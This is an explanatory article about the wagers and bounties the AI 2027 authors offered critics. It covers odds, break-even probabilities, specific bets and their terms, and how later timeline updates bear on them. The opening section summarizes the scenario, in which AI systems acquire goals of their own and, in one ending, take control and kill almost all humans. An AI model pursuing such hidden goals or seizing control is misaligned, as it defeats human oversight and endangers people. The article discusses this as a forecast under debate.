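# The bets that the AI 2027 authors offered their critics

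## What did the AI 2027 authors predict, and what did they offer their critics?

AI 2027 is a scenario of how artificial intelligence might overtake human abilities within a few years. Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published it on its own website on 3 April 2025. Kokotajlo runs the AI Futures Project, the small nonprofit behind the scenario, and worked on governance at OpenAI until 2024. In 2021 he wrote an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, and Alexander, in *Introducing AI 2027* (2025), credited him with getting most of the following years right. Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of a forecasting programme run by RAND, the American research institute. Larsen founded an AI safety advocacy group, and Dean, then a Harvard student, worked on the computing and security forecasts. Alexander, a well-known blogger, rewrote the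 others' drafts to make them readable.

The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain. Lifland retold it in August 2026 in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. Through 2025 and 2026, AI systems get better at coding and begin to speed up AI research. In early 2027 they come close to fully automating coding, and China steals the files that make up OpenBrain's leading model. An intelligence explosion follows, in which AI improves AI, and within about a year the systems far exceed the best humans at every cognitive task. They have also acquired goals of their own. Warning signs leak to the press, and a committee of officials and company staff votes on whether to slow down. In one ending OpenBrain races on, and by 2030 the AIs control nearly everything and kill almost all humans. In the other, the company switches to a safer way of building AI, and its systems turn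 out to serve human aims.

The authors tried to make their story possible to bet on by attaching dates and numbers to it. Without them, nobody could say afterwards whether it had come true. In the story, OpenBrain has a superhuman coder (an AI that can take over the coding work of the company's best engineers) by April 2027. The leading AI company earns $140 billion in 2027. Only 4% of Americans name AI that year when the polling company Gallup asks them for the country's most important problem.

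Not every detail is fair to bet against, though. Lifland told AXRP that the authors tried to write down what they thought most likely on the large matters, such as timing, misaligned goals and government involvement, but had to fill in the rest. For instance, they gave the AIs a specific set of goals that they thought was perhaps 10% or 20% likely. A critic who bet against such a detail would often be betting against something the authors didn't expect either.

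### Why 2027, if the authors expected it later

The year in the title, which has caused much confusion, was the authors' modal year, the single year they thought most likely. Their median years, by which they thought the event as likely as not to have happened, were later. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives the figures for April 2025. Kokotajlo's median for AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks) was 2028. Lifland's was 2031, and his median for the superhuman coder was 2030. Alexander wrote only that he and other members of the team had medians "later in the 2020s or early 2030s". There are no known separate figures for Larsen or Dean.

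The scenario also came with a research supplement on timelines, and some of its contributors gave even later dates. In *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, Schwarz reported a median forecast of 2033 from his forecasting company, FutureSearch, and 2028 from Nikola Jurkovic, another contributor.

The most likely date in a forecast (the mode) can come before the median because possible delays stretch the forecast toward later dates. When a reader named Yitzi wrote an alternative scenario in which a market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protest hold AI back, the team answered with rough arithmetic. Suppose that each of three such shocks has a 30% chance of happening. Each is unlikely, so a scenario made up of likely events leaves them all out. But if they are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, so at least one delay is more likely than not.

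Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the project began, and it moved to 2028 only about two months before publication. Alexander explained that the authors kept 2027 partly because it "would be annoying to change", and he suggested that readers treat the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario". Some readers still found the choice misleading, and in November 2025 the authors added a note to the foreword explaining that 2027 had been their mode, the single most likely year.

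Shortly after AI 2027 came out, Lifland wrote that each author saw at least a 20% chance of a superhuman coder by 2027, and that Kokotajlo put it at nearly 50%. By that estimate, Kokotajlo should have declined an even-money bet on his own scenario's date, because he would have expected to lose slightly.

### Odds, break-even probability and calibration

Uneven stakes can solve that problem. Suppose someone stakes $100 to win $300 if a superhuman coder arrives by the end of 2027. If that has probability *p*, the bettor's average gain is 300*p* − 100(1 − *p*) dollars, or 400*p* − 100. This is zero when *p* is 25%, the bet's break-even probability. Dividing the bettor's stake by the sum of both stakes gives the same result, since 100 / (100 + 300) = 25%.

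An author who puts the chance of a superhuman coder at 50%, close to Kokotajlo's figure, would expect to gain $100 on average from the bet. A co-author who puts it at 20% would expect to lose $20, so the two could reasonably disagree about taking it. The critic stakes $300 to win $100, and should accept only if the chance of no superhuman coder is above 75%. If both sides accept, an onlooker learns that the author probably puts the chance of a superhuman coder above 25% and the critic below it, but not how far above or below.

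A forecaster is well calibrated if stated probabilities match results, so that about 70% of the things the forecaster calls 70% likely happen. Checking this takes a good number of forecasts, because if someone gives an event a 25% chance and it happens, the 25% may still have been right.

### The bets and bounties programme

The authors wanted people to argue with them. In the foreword Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that concrete predictions, together with public disagreement from others, "make it possible to evaluate years later who was right". They also hoped to start a broad debate about where AI was heading, and they put up money to encourage it. AI Futures Project's *About Us* lists four offers:

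- $100 to anyone who finds an error in the team's work.
- At least $250 to anyone who changes the team's mind on an important forecast, to the point where they would have written the scenario substantially differently.
- A bet, for anyone who disagrees about a forecast. The wording is only that the team would "love to find" one.
- $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario. The team named three existing pieces that would have met its standard: *AI and Leviathan*, *A History of The Future* and *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years*.

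The team set no stakes, judges or deadlines in this list, and linked to a separate page for further information.

The bounties and the bets suited different kinds of critic. Someone who found a mistake in the modelling could collect $100 at once and risked nothing, but the authors decided whether it was a mistake. The $250 offer depended even more on their judgment, since only they could say whether they had changed their minds. A bettor had to put up a stake and perhaps wait years, but the bet would be settled by what happened in the world, not by the authors' opinion of the critic's reasoning. A critic who didn't dispute the equations but thought AI would progress more slowly could earn nothing from either bounty without persuading the authors.

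Critics could propose a bet by filling in an online form or tagging one of the authors on Twitter. A few weeks after publication, AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism* reported that many people had done so, and that the team had confirmed two bets and was looking for more. Most proposals came down to whether an intelligence explosion would happen in 2027 or 2028, and the team did not want to keep making the same bet. It asked for bets on other questions, especially conditional bets that would count only if an intelligence explosion happened first.

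### The $500 for titotal

The only bounty payment on record is $500 to titotal, a pseudonymous blogger and computational physicist who published a very long critique in June 2025. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* that everyone agreed the critique was of high quality.

The critique targeted the timelines supplement, AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast*. One of the supplement's two methods builds on work by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR's "time horizon" is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a given rate of success. *Timelines Forecast* estimates how long a horizon a superhuman coder would need, and then when the trend would reach that length. It starts from a horizon of 15 minutes at 80% success, with the first doubling taking 4.5 months. In one version of the model, each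 later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

titotal worked out what that last assumption implies. The doublings take 4.5 months, then 4.05, then about 3.6, and so on, and the whole infinite series adds up to 4.5 / 0.1, or 45 months. In under four years the time horizon becomes infinite. It does so whatever the starting point and however demanding the definition of a superhuman coder. A Reddit user had already shown something similar by running the team's code with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds. The most likely arrival date was still the middle of 2026, although the median moved out to 2035. The forecasters had put no uncertainty on the 10% figure, which titotal found to be among the most influential numbers in the model.

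Other objections concerned the evidence. The team had argued that AI companies now release models sooner after training them, and that this made accelerating growth more plausible. titotal pointed out that shorter delays make it less plausible. If older models sat unreleased for longer, they were finished earlier than their release dates suggest, so real progress between models was slower than it looks. titotal also found that the forecasters' dates for the top score on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, didn't fit their own time-horizon forecast. And a graph that the team had promoted on Twitter did not represent what their forecasting model typically produced.

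Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo, and conceded all three of these last points. They dropped the argument about release dates, apologised for the graph, and accepted that RE-Bench perhaps did not belong in the model. They also admitted that some of their writing was unclear, because the case they had labelled "exponential" grew faster than exponentially once AI began to speed up its own development. At the listed price, three errors would have earned $300. Lifland described the $500 as a token of appreciation and didn't break it down.

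The AI 2027 authors still thought that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility, and that titotal's points weren't strong enough to change that view. Lifland had given accelerating growth a 45% chance in the original model. He argued that someone who ruled it out but accepted the other assumptions should still put the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 above 10%.

The underlying disagreement was about what such a model is for. titotal objected to publishing precise-looking curves based on so little data. Lifland answered that no forecast of AGI can avoid guesswork, that theirs was the "least bad" available, and that publishing the guesses lets other people criticise them. This seems a fair defence of publishing the forecast but a weak defence of its precision. In the discussion that followed, Lifland conceded part of titotal's point, agreeing that having so many freely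 chosen parameters was a reason to distrust the forecast.

The critique may have had more effect than the first reply suggested. Lifland later added that changes resulting from the critique might well move the team's median significantly. In July 2025 he moved his own median for AGI from 2031 to 2033, and AI Futures Project attributes the change partly to corrections in the timelines model. The prize money probably didn't prompt the critique. titotal had been content to wait for the predictions to fail, and looked into the code only because the scenario kept spreading.

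### Prizes and later offers

No winner of the $2,500 prize is known. Yitzi's scenario was the first alternative the team discussed in public. AI Futures Project welcomed it as just what the authors had hoped for and agreed that events could go that way, but didn't mention any money.

It is also unclear whether the team still takes bets. The list of offers was still on its website in March 2026, and the scenario's foreword still linked to it in September 2026. But one person who reports having bet with the team wrote in 2026 of the time "back when they were accepting them", which suggests that the team has stopped taking bets, though there is no known announcement of this.

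The team published another scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in 2026, but is not known to have offered similar bets with it. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) mentions the new scenario and checks the old one's predictions against events, but does not mention bets. In January 2026, Lifland did invite readers of AI Futures Project's blog to forecast the year's benchmark scores, company revenues and public opinion.

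## Which bets were agreed, and on what terms?

AI Futures Project published the terms of the two bets it confirmed, in a few lines each.

### Diego Basch and the superhuman coder

Diego Basch, a software entrepreneur, bets that AI will not reach the superhuman coder milestone by the end of 2028. The loser pays $100, so the break-even probability is 50%. Guillermo Rauch, who runs the web software company Vercel, will judge.

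Lifland's median was 2030, so he should have expected to lose money on the bet, although his 80% interval ran from 2026 to beyond 2050. Kokotajlo expected superhuman coders sooner. Shortly after publication, he told a critic online that he gave them a 50% chance of arriving by mid-2028, which makes an even bet on the end of that year slightly favourable. The team wrote "we" and didn't specify whose $100 was at risk, but the bet fits Kokotajlo's forecast much better than Lifland's.

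One of the two models behind the team's forecast also contained a bug that made the milestone look closer. The forecasters assumed that AI would speed up AI research more and more on the way to a superhuman coder. Suppose research runs at 1.1 times its normal speed today and will run at 8.5 times when the coder arrives. Halfway there, their intended formula gives a speed of 1.87 times normal, but the code gave 3.06. In a note added in December 2025, they estimated that the bug had moved the model's median about nine months earlier, which matters for a bet with a fixed deadline.

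The milestone itself has a precise definition. In *Timelines Forecast*, AI Futures Project defines a superhuman coder by what the company that owns it could do with 5% of its computing power:

- It could run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers.
- On average, each agent would finish the coding tasks of AI research 30 times faster than the company's best engineer.
- The agents could handle tasks in any of the human researchers' areas of expertise.

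A company with 1,000 research engineers would therefore need to be able to run 30,000 agents on 5% of its computers, with each agent finishing in a day what takes the company's best engineer a month of work. The definition covers writing the code for an experiment, but not coming up with the experiment or deciding which one to run first. Lifland and Jurkovic expected the first such system to have research judgment at least as good as that of a typical researcher at a leading company, but did not require it.

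This is precise, but Rauch may find it hard to judge. He would need to know how a company divides up its computing power and how fast its best engineer works, and companies rarely publish either. He can't settle the question with METR's time horizons, because the forecasters disagreed about how long a horizon a superhuman coder would need. Lifland's central estimate was 10 years and Jurkovic's was six weeks.

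The published terms also leave out two points that could decide the bet. *Timelines Forecast* predicts when the leading company will develop a superhuman coder internally, possibly before the public hears of it. The terms don't specify who would win if a company had one in December 2028 but announced it in March 2029. The forecast also assumes no war or other catastrophe, no major supply disruption and no deliberate slowdown. The published terms include no such exceptions, so if governments halted AI development in 2027, Basch would presumably win.

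### Jan Kulveit and the 2021 scenario

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher in Prague, bets that as of April 2028, AI 2027 will have turned out less accurate than Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*.

Kokotajlo posted the earlier scenario in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. It describes each year from 2022 to 2026. In it, language models grow and learn to handle images, chatbots become popular, and people link models together to carry out longer tasks. Governments and political movements use AI for propaganda and censorship. These political predictions have held up less well, and one of the AI 2027 authors has since acknowledged that AI propaganda has been less effective than feared. Still, the post has a good reputation, and Kulveit is betting that Kokotajlo won't match it.

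The judges will be "some subset" of six candidates. Three are people: Zvi Mowshowitz, the blogger who reviewed titotal's critique; Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting; and Daniel Eth, who writes about AI policy. The other three will be the best AI systems when the bet resolves. The team did not explain who would choose the subset or what would happen in a tie.

It also did not explain how to measure accuracy, which is a larger gap. If 2027 passed without an intelligence explosion, a judge who counted correct statements might still give AI 2027 a good score for 2025 and 2026, while one who cared mainly about the biggest claim would fail it. The two scenarios also differ in difficulty, since the 2021 post does not include an intelligence explosion.

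The odds are puzzling too. As printed, the team receives $800 if AI 2027 proves as accurate as the older post and pays Kulveit $100 if it doesn't. The team would therefore break even with a 1/9 (about 11%) chance of winning, while Kulveit would need a chance of about 89%. Yet the team jokes in its post that Kokotajlo's offer of 8:1 odds was "criminal" and that "we're basically giving money away to Jan".

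The joke fits the opposite arrangement, in which the team pays $800 if it loses and receives $100 if it wins. The team would then need to be about 89% sure of AI 2027 to break even, and the complaint would be fair. If the two scenarios are equally likely to come out ahead, the team gains $350 on average under the printed terms and loses $350 under the reverse. The amounts may have been printed the wrong way round, or the joke may be muddled. Neither Kulveit nor Kokotajlo seems to have explained the odds in public. The printed terms are the only ones available, but they are weak evidence of how confident either man was.

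### A bet on economic growth, by one side's account

The only source for a third bet is a 2026 blog comment, and the team does not appear to have confirmed it. The commenter described having bet the team that US real GDP, the country's total output adjusted for inflation, would not grow by more than 20% a year on average over any five-year period ending during the bet's term. The bet would resolve in 2030. The commenter did not name a judge or the stakes, and without the stakes the break-even probability cannot be calculated.

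The commenter got 20% by multiplying the highest five-year average growth on record, about 13.3% in 1943, by one and a half. Growth of 20% a year for five years would make the economy about two and a half times as large (1.2⁵ ≈ 2.49). This would be very hard to reach by 2030, because if the economy grew by an ordinary 2.5% in both 2026 and 2027, it would have to grow by about 33% in each of the next three years. Someone could expect superhuman AI in 2027 and still think this unlikely, because factories and power stations take time to build.

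The same commenter also "offered" a simpler version, that growth would not exceed 28% in any single year. It is unclear from the comment whether the team accepted it. The difference matters because one year of 30% growth among four ordinary years would break the 28% limit, but average only about 7.5% over the five years.

### The bet that Kokotajlo has already won

Kokotajlo made another bet in 2025 with Cole Wyeth, a researcher who works on AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent. Wyeth bet that METR's time horizon would level off before it reached eight hours. He suspected that much of the recent progress was an illusion created by training AI systems too closely on the tests, and he trusted METR's measurements to reveal it.

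*i underestimated ai capabilities again* (2026) recounts that in January 2026 the longest horizon METR had measured was about five hours, at a success rate of around half. METR then tested Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic, and Wyeth conceded the bet. He had expected for a couple of months that he would lose, but the score still surprised him, and he now thought very short timelines more likely than not. He congratulated Kokotajlo and added that both of them had hoped Kokotajlo would lose. Kokotajlo asked him to give the money to GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor people, and send a picture of the receipt.

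This bet was easy to settle because METR publishes the number, but it tested something narrower than the disagreement behind it. Another sceptic had told Kokotajlo that he could readily imagine AI passing METR's eight-hour tests and still being unable to do a software engineer's day of work. Kokotajlo's win gives someone with that view little reason to change it.

### What fuller terms look like

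In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill, the economist Benjamin Moll and three others, none of them an AI 2027 author, agreed a much larger bet on whether AI will cause explosive growth. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), their written agreement, covers much that the AI 2027 team left out of its few lines of terms.

MacAskill's side stakes $60,000 against $240,000, which gives a break-even probability of 20%. It wins if US real GDP per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15% above its previous peak, defined as the highest level in any quarter at least a year earlier. The parties name the exact government data series. They chose the previous peak because recovery from a deep recession could otherwise count as a win. If output per person fell by 15% and then recovered, it would grow by nearly 18% without exceeding its earlier level.

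Under other clauses, only human beings count as people, even if official statistics one day include AI systems in the population. If growth comes out between 14.5% and 15.5%, the parties will wait for the government's third estimate. The bet settles as soon as a qualifying quarter appears, and later revisions to the data can't reopen it.

The agreement consists of three separate bets, each between two people. In one, MacAskill risks $10,000 against $40,000 from Moll and has no claim on anyone else. All the sums rise with inflation. If MacAskill wins, Moll will send the money to a charity working on AI safety or similar risks. Nobody has put money aside, and the parties will choose an arbiter for disputes later.

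Some years before AI 2027, Kokotajlo accepted a bet with different payment terms. Another forecaster paid him $1,000 immediately, and he agreed to return $1,100, adjusted for inflation, if there was no AGI in 2030. Ignoring what he could earn on the money in the meantime, he breaks even if the chance of AGI is 1/11, or about 9%. These terms suit someone who expects AGI, because he gets the money while it is still useful. The bet's weakness is its definition of AGI. The two men listed some abilities that an AGI should have, such as solving hard unsolved mathematical problems, but described the list as a moving goalpost and left the decision to an arbiter, Ramana Kumar.

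The team wanted its bets to show who had been right, and an argument over what counts as a superhuman coder would spoil that result even in a $100 bet like the one with Basch. The money alone probably didn't call for several pages of terms.

### How the open bets stand

The likely winner of the Basch bet has changed back and forth with the team's forecasts. In May 2025, Lifland revised both of his models in response to feedback. The median forecast for the arrival of a superhuman coder moved from 2027 to 2029 in one model and from 2028 to 2030 in the other, so both medians fell after Basch's deadline.

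At the end of the year the team replaced those models with a new one, described in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), and began to forecast a slightly different milestone, the "Automated Coder". This is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It is easier to reach than the superhuman coder because it doesn't require any particular speed or share of computing power. Even so, Kokotajlo's median for it was late 2029, so even he, the most bullish member of the team, should by then have expected Basch to win.

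Three months later, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder earlier, to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. New models had kept up the fast growth in METR's time horizons, and Kokotajlo now estimated that the horizon was doubling every 4 months rather than every 5.5. Because of Claude Opus 4.6, the model that made Wyeth lose his bet, Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. By August their timelines were slightly shorter still, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

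The largest change came on 10 November 2026. METR had estimated that Anthropic's AI progress was about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI had caused most of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put the real world five months ahead of AI 2027 on this measure. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November at under 4%.

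The update says all its authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. It defines this as roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers in the world without any AI. This milestone differs from the one in Basch's bet because the researcher must be able to come up with ideas and choose experiments as well as write the code. In AI 2027 the coder arrives before the researcher, so if the new forecast is right, Basch will probably lose at least a year before his deadline. Even the slowest method in the November post gives mid-2028 for the researcher, which is still before the deadline.

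The critic could still win the bet in two ways. The new milestone doesn't require the AI to work 30 times faster than the best engineer using 5% of the company's computers, as the superhuman coder must, so a strict judge could accept that the researcher had arrived and still rule that the superhuman coder had not. Lifland and colleagues are also urging the whole industry to pause, and if they succeed, they may well lose the bet.

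It is harder to say who is ahead in the Kulveit bet. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on the measures they could quantify was about 65% of the scenario's pace, and that most of the other predictions were on schedule. In July 2026 they raised the figure to about 75%. At a steady 65%, the scenario's progression from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, so it would be under way but unfinished when the judges decide in April 2028.

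The result also depends heavily on which predictions the judges choose and when they assess them. A critic pointed out that, by the team's own grading, AI was giving researchers only 17% of the speed-up that the scenario had predicted. One of the authors replied that the leading AI companies' revenue had since exceeded the prediction. By November the team thought that the speed-up had exceeded it too. These grades cover only AI 2027, but Kulveit's bet also needs a grade for *What 2026 Looks Like*, and the team does not appear to have published one on the same scale.

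## Which bets were not agreed, and why?

The AI 2027 team never published the offers it received. A few weeks after the scenario came out, AI Futures Project said it was gradually working through a "pile" of them. For most offers that led to no confirmed bet, there is no way to tell whether the team refused, the critic lost interest or nobody answered. The team said its difficulty with the pile as a whole was that it could bet on an intelligence explosion in 2027–2028 only so many times "before it gets boring".

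### Ten bets on one event

Repeating one bet is riskier than making unrelated bets and gives onlookers less evidence. These are better reasons than boredom to stop. Suppose ten critics each bet the team $100 at even odds that there will be no intelligence explosion by the end of 2028. The team would win or lose all ten bets together, so it would in effect have made one $1,000 bet. With ten unrelated bets, each with a 50% chance of winning, it would lose all ten only about once in a thousand times. Onlookers could also compare the team's forecasts with ten results instead of one.

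The odds may have mattered too, though the team didn't mention them. An even bet on an explosion by 2028 was roughly fair by Kokotajlo's timelines but a poor one by Lifland's longer timelines.

The conditional bets that the team asked for instead would have suited several critics, who could have bet on how an intelligence explosion would go even if they thought one unlikely. Max Harms, who mostly liked the scenario, thought that AI companies would release their very advanced models to the public, whereas in AI 2027 the companies keep those models internal. Steve Newman argued that at least one part of AI research would not speed up and would hold back the rest.

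This works because the probability of the explosion doesn't affect which side of the bet each person prefers. Say an author gives the explosion a 40% chance and thinks that, if it comes, the leading company is 80% likely to keep its best model secret. The author expects to gain 0.4 × (80 − 20), or $24, from an even $100 bet on secrecy. A critic might give the explosion only a 10% chance, and secrecy a 30% chance if it happens. The critic expects to gain 0.1 × (70 − 30), or $4, by betting against secrecy. Both should accept, even though the author thinks the explosion is four times as likely as the critic does.

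Conditional bets also have drawbacks. They all lapse if there is no intelligence explosion, so nobody learns anything from them. If there is one, the winner is paid during it, when money may not be worth much. There is no public sign that anyone agreed such a bet with the team.

Some bets would have needed no conditions. The host of the YouTube channel AI Explained thought that the authors underestimated how angry the public would be about AIs that can hack on their own. The authors stood by their forecast that 4% of respondents would name AI in Gallup's "most important problem" poll, and pointed out that 1% had named climate change the month before. Gallup publishes the figure, so a bet on it would have been easy to settle, but there seems to have been no bet.

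### Freddie deBoer's 17 conditions

The best-documented offer that did not lead to a bet went to one author, Scott Alexander, in February 2026. Freddie deBoer, a writer and former academic who thinks the excitement about AI has become a kind of mania, offered to bet him $5,000, apparently at even odds, that the American economy would stay "normal" until 14 February 2029. In *AI and the Economy*, the economist Arnold Kling quotes deBoer as saying he chose the economy because official statistics are more or less objective, while terms like AGI "let people move the goalposts endlessly".

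To win, deBoer needed all 17 of his conditions to hold on the final date. These are the main ones:

| Measure | deBoer loses if |
|---|---|
| Unemployment | it is above 18% |
| Real GDP | it is more than 30% below or 35% above its February 2026 level |
| Labour productivity | it grows more than 8% in any year, or 20% over the three years |
| S&P 500 share index | it is more than 60% below or 225% above its February 2026 level |
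| Jobs in professional and business services | they fall by more than 35% |
| Jobs for software developers, accountants, lawyers, consultants and writers, combined | they fall by more than 45% |
| Jobs in any one occupational category | they fall by 50% or more |

The other conditions concern inflation, profits, wages, inequality and the share of people in work or looking for it. Most of the limits are very wide. DeBoer would still win if GDP grew by 10% a year for three years, or if unemployment reached 17%. None of the conditions is specific to AI, so he could also lose because of a war or a pandemic.

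The occupational condition is much tighter than the others, and readers noticed this at once. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which collects the figures, sorts jobs into a few broad groups and into hundreds of narrow occupations, and deBoer didn't specify which he meant. A broad group such as healthcare support is very unlikely to halve in three years, but a narrow occupation such as interpreters and translators might. On the forum LessWrong, *zeshen's shortform* sided with deBoer on every condition except this one.

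Traders on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, gave deBoer a 61% chance that month in *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* The limits were generous, but he needed all 17 conditions to hold. If each had a 97% chance of holding and they were independent, all of them would hold only about 60% of the time. In a companion market, *Will the US economy still be normal*, traders priced the conditions separately and gave the occupational one a 71% chance. Together, the two prices imply that if the occupational condition held, the other 16 would all hold about 86% of the time. An AI trading bot on the site estimated deBoer's chance at 85–90%.

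One trader refused to trade in the market because the result would mean little. Growth just short of deBoer's limits would be unprecedented and would support Alexander's view of AI, but deBoer would still win the bet. Alexander could also win because one small occupation collapsed while the rest of the economy carried on as usual, which is close to what deBoer expects. The trader's objection seems right, though setting a minimum size for the occupation would have fixed the second problem.

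### Was Alexander retreating?

Precariat Musings' *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off* quotes Alexander as replying that his median for AGI was in the "early 2030s" and that large economic effects might take a few more years. He then made a counter-offer: "If you want to make the same bet for 2036, I'm game."

According to TBPN Digest's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026), deBoer later said in an interview that Alexander had balked and asked for ten years. He called this a "motte-and-bailey", which means making a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. There is no sign that the two men agreed on a date.

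Alexander's published forecasts mostly clear him of this. He had given much the same median when AI 2027 came out. In *My AI Opinions*, posted on his blog Astral Codex Ten on 11 June 2026, he defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He adds that he hasn't changed his mind since AI 2027, and points to an old remark that there was "only like 20% chance" of events moving as fast as the scenario. A median of 2034 is perhaps only a little later than "early 2030s".

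He also forecasts a delay, which he calls the diffusion gap, between the arrival of AGI and the point when AI does half of all knowledge-work jobs. He gives a 25% chance that it lasts less than three years and a 50% chance that it lasts less than ten. For AI to be doing half of knowledge work by February 2029, AGI would have to arrive by about 2027 and then spread in well under three years. If the two are independent, the chance of both is at most roughly 25% × 25%, or 6%. One of deBoer's conditions could fail long before AI did half of all knowledge work, so Alexander's chance of winning was higher, but nothing in his forecasts supports a chance near the 50% he would have needed at even odds.

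A reader of the June post made a mistake similar to deBoer's. The reader took Alexander's 25% chance of AGI by 2027 and offered him a bet on employment in knowledge work. Alexander would win $3,000 if it was collapsing by the end of that year and lose $1,000 if it was not. Those odds are fair for an event with a 25% chance, but Alexander had given that figure for AGI and expected any effect on jobs to come later.

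Still, deBoer had some reason to feel that Alexander had changed his position. AI 2027 lists Alexander as an author and describes superhuman AI transforming the world well before 2029, so a reader who took it as his forecast would expect him to accept the bet. Alexander actually thought the scenario was possible but faster than he expected. Different odds could have reflected that view just as well as a different date, but neither man seems to have suggested them. If deBoer had put up $5,000 against Alexander's $1,000, Alexander would have needed only a 17% chance of winning to break even.

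The later date also changed the bet more than Alexander implied. Over ten years, growth of about 3% a year would push GDP past deBoer's 35% limit. Share prices would pass their limit by rising 12.5% a year, which would be strong but not unheard-of for a decade. A small occupation would have ten years instead of three to shrink by half. Alexander could therefore have won in 2036 without AI having changed very much. He may have been glad of that margin, because his own most likely scenario has AI automating half of all jobs only in the late 2030s. For the bet to test the same disagreement, they would have had to rewrite most of the limits.

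### Paying the believer first

Even with the right date and fair odds, someone who expects AI to transform the world may have little use for the winnings. They couldn't collect if AI killed everyone, and an extra $100 would hardly matter if it made everyone rich. Suppose someone gives an intelligence explosion a 50% chance and expects money to be worth a tenth as much to them afterwards. On an even $100 bet, a win is worth only $10 in today's terms, so on average they lose $45. They would need the other side to put up $1,000 against their $100 to break even. Turning down an even bet is therefore weak evidence that someone secretly thinks the event unlikely.

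The economist Bryan Caplan got round this in a 2017 bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warning that AI will destroy humanity. Under the terms in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 at once, and Yudkowsky must pay him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. This lets the pessimist use the money before the predicted catastrophe and still gives the optimist a profit if the world survives. Kokotajlo's older bet on AGI works the same way.

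A larger bet of this kind shows how it can go wrong. Vasco Grilo, a donor who had come to prefer animal welfare to AI safety as a cause, made it in 2024 with Greg Colbourn, an investor who thought AGI was at most five years away and about 90% likely to end in doom. Grilo (2024), in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, gives these terms:

- Grilo paid €10,000 immediately to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports.
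- If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they pay €20,000, adjusted for US inflation since April 2024.
- The payment is due in January 2028 and goes to Grilo or an organisation he chooses. If he can't choose, it goes to the last one he named, which when he wrote was The Humane League, an animal charity.

Colbourn thought there was about a 50% chance that he would never have to pay, so he expected to break even by receiving €10,000 now and owing €20,000 later. Grilo expected shares to turn €10,000 into about €12,000 over the same period after inflation, so he would come out ahead with the bet if he received at least 60% of what Colbourn owed. He expected to receive about 90%.

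Commenters told Colbourn he had made a bad deal. One pointed out that he could borrow €10,000, give it to PauseAI and repay about €15,000 four years later. He wouldn't have to repay the loan if the world ended either, so it was better than the bet whatever he believed about AI. Colbourn answered that he couldn't get a bank loan without a stable income, and that loans against his cryptocurrency cost about 10% a year and put his collateral at risk. Even at 10%, he would have owed only about €14,200.

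Others asked how Grilo could be sure that Colbourn would pay him. Someone who expects the world to end has little reason to save for 2028. If Colbourn had locked away €20,000 as a guarantee, he would have been better off giving €10,000 of it to PauseAI himself. He offered his reputation as security instead, because he had heard that a contract secured on his house probably wouldn't be enforceable. Grilo trusted him partly because Colbourn was betting for a cause.

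Colbourn agreed that his main aim was to show how serious he was about the danger, and he would have preferred an opponent who dismissed it altogether. Some commenters disliked this, because someone willing to lose money for publicity may not believe the odds he accepts. The bet probably shows that Colbourn was very worried, but it is much weaker evidence that he put the chance of doom by 2028 at 50%.

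Grilo later made the AI 2027 authors a similar offer. In a comment on the scenario's announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, he wrote that he was open to betting up to $10,000 against short AI timelines. He accepted that this wouldn't suit people certain of doom or utopia soon after AGI, but called that certainty a "super extreme view". He responded to the objection about cheaper loans by saying that people should take those loans first and then his bet as well, as long as it still left them better off. None of the authors has replied publicly. In September 2025 he announced a $2,000 bet with another forecaster, David Manheim, that US unemployment in 2027 will be below 8%.

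### Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil

Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, disagreed by enough to make a bet worthwhile for both, but they did not make one. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) brought them together in November 2026 for *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Kokotajlo put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 above 50%, and Erdil put it at 10–20%. Erdil doubted that AI systems could keep speeding up research for long without more computing power and data.

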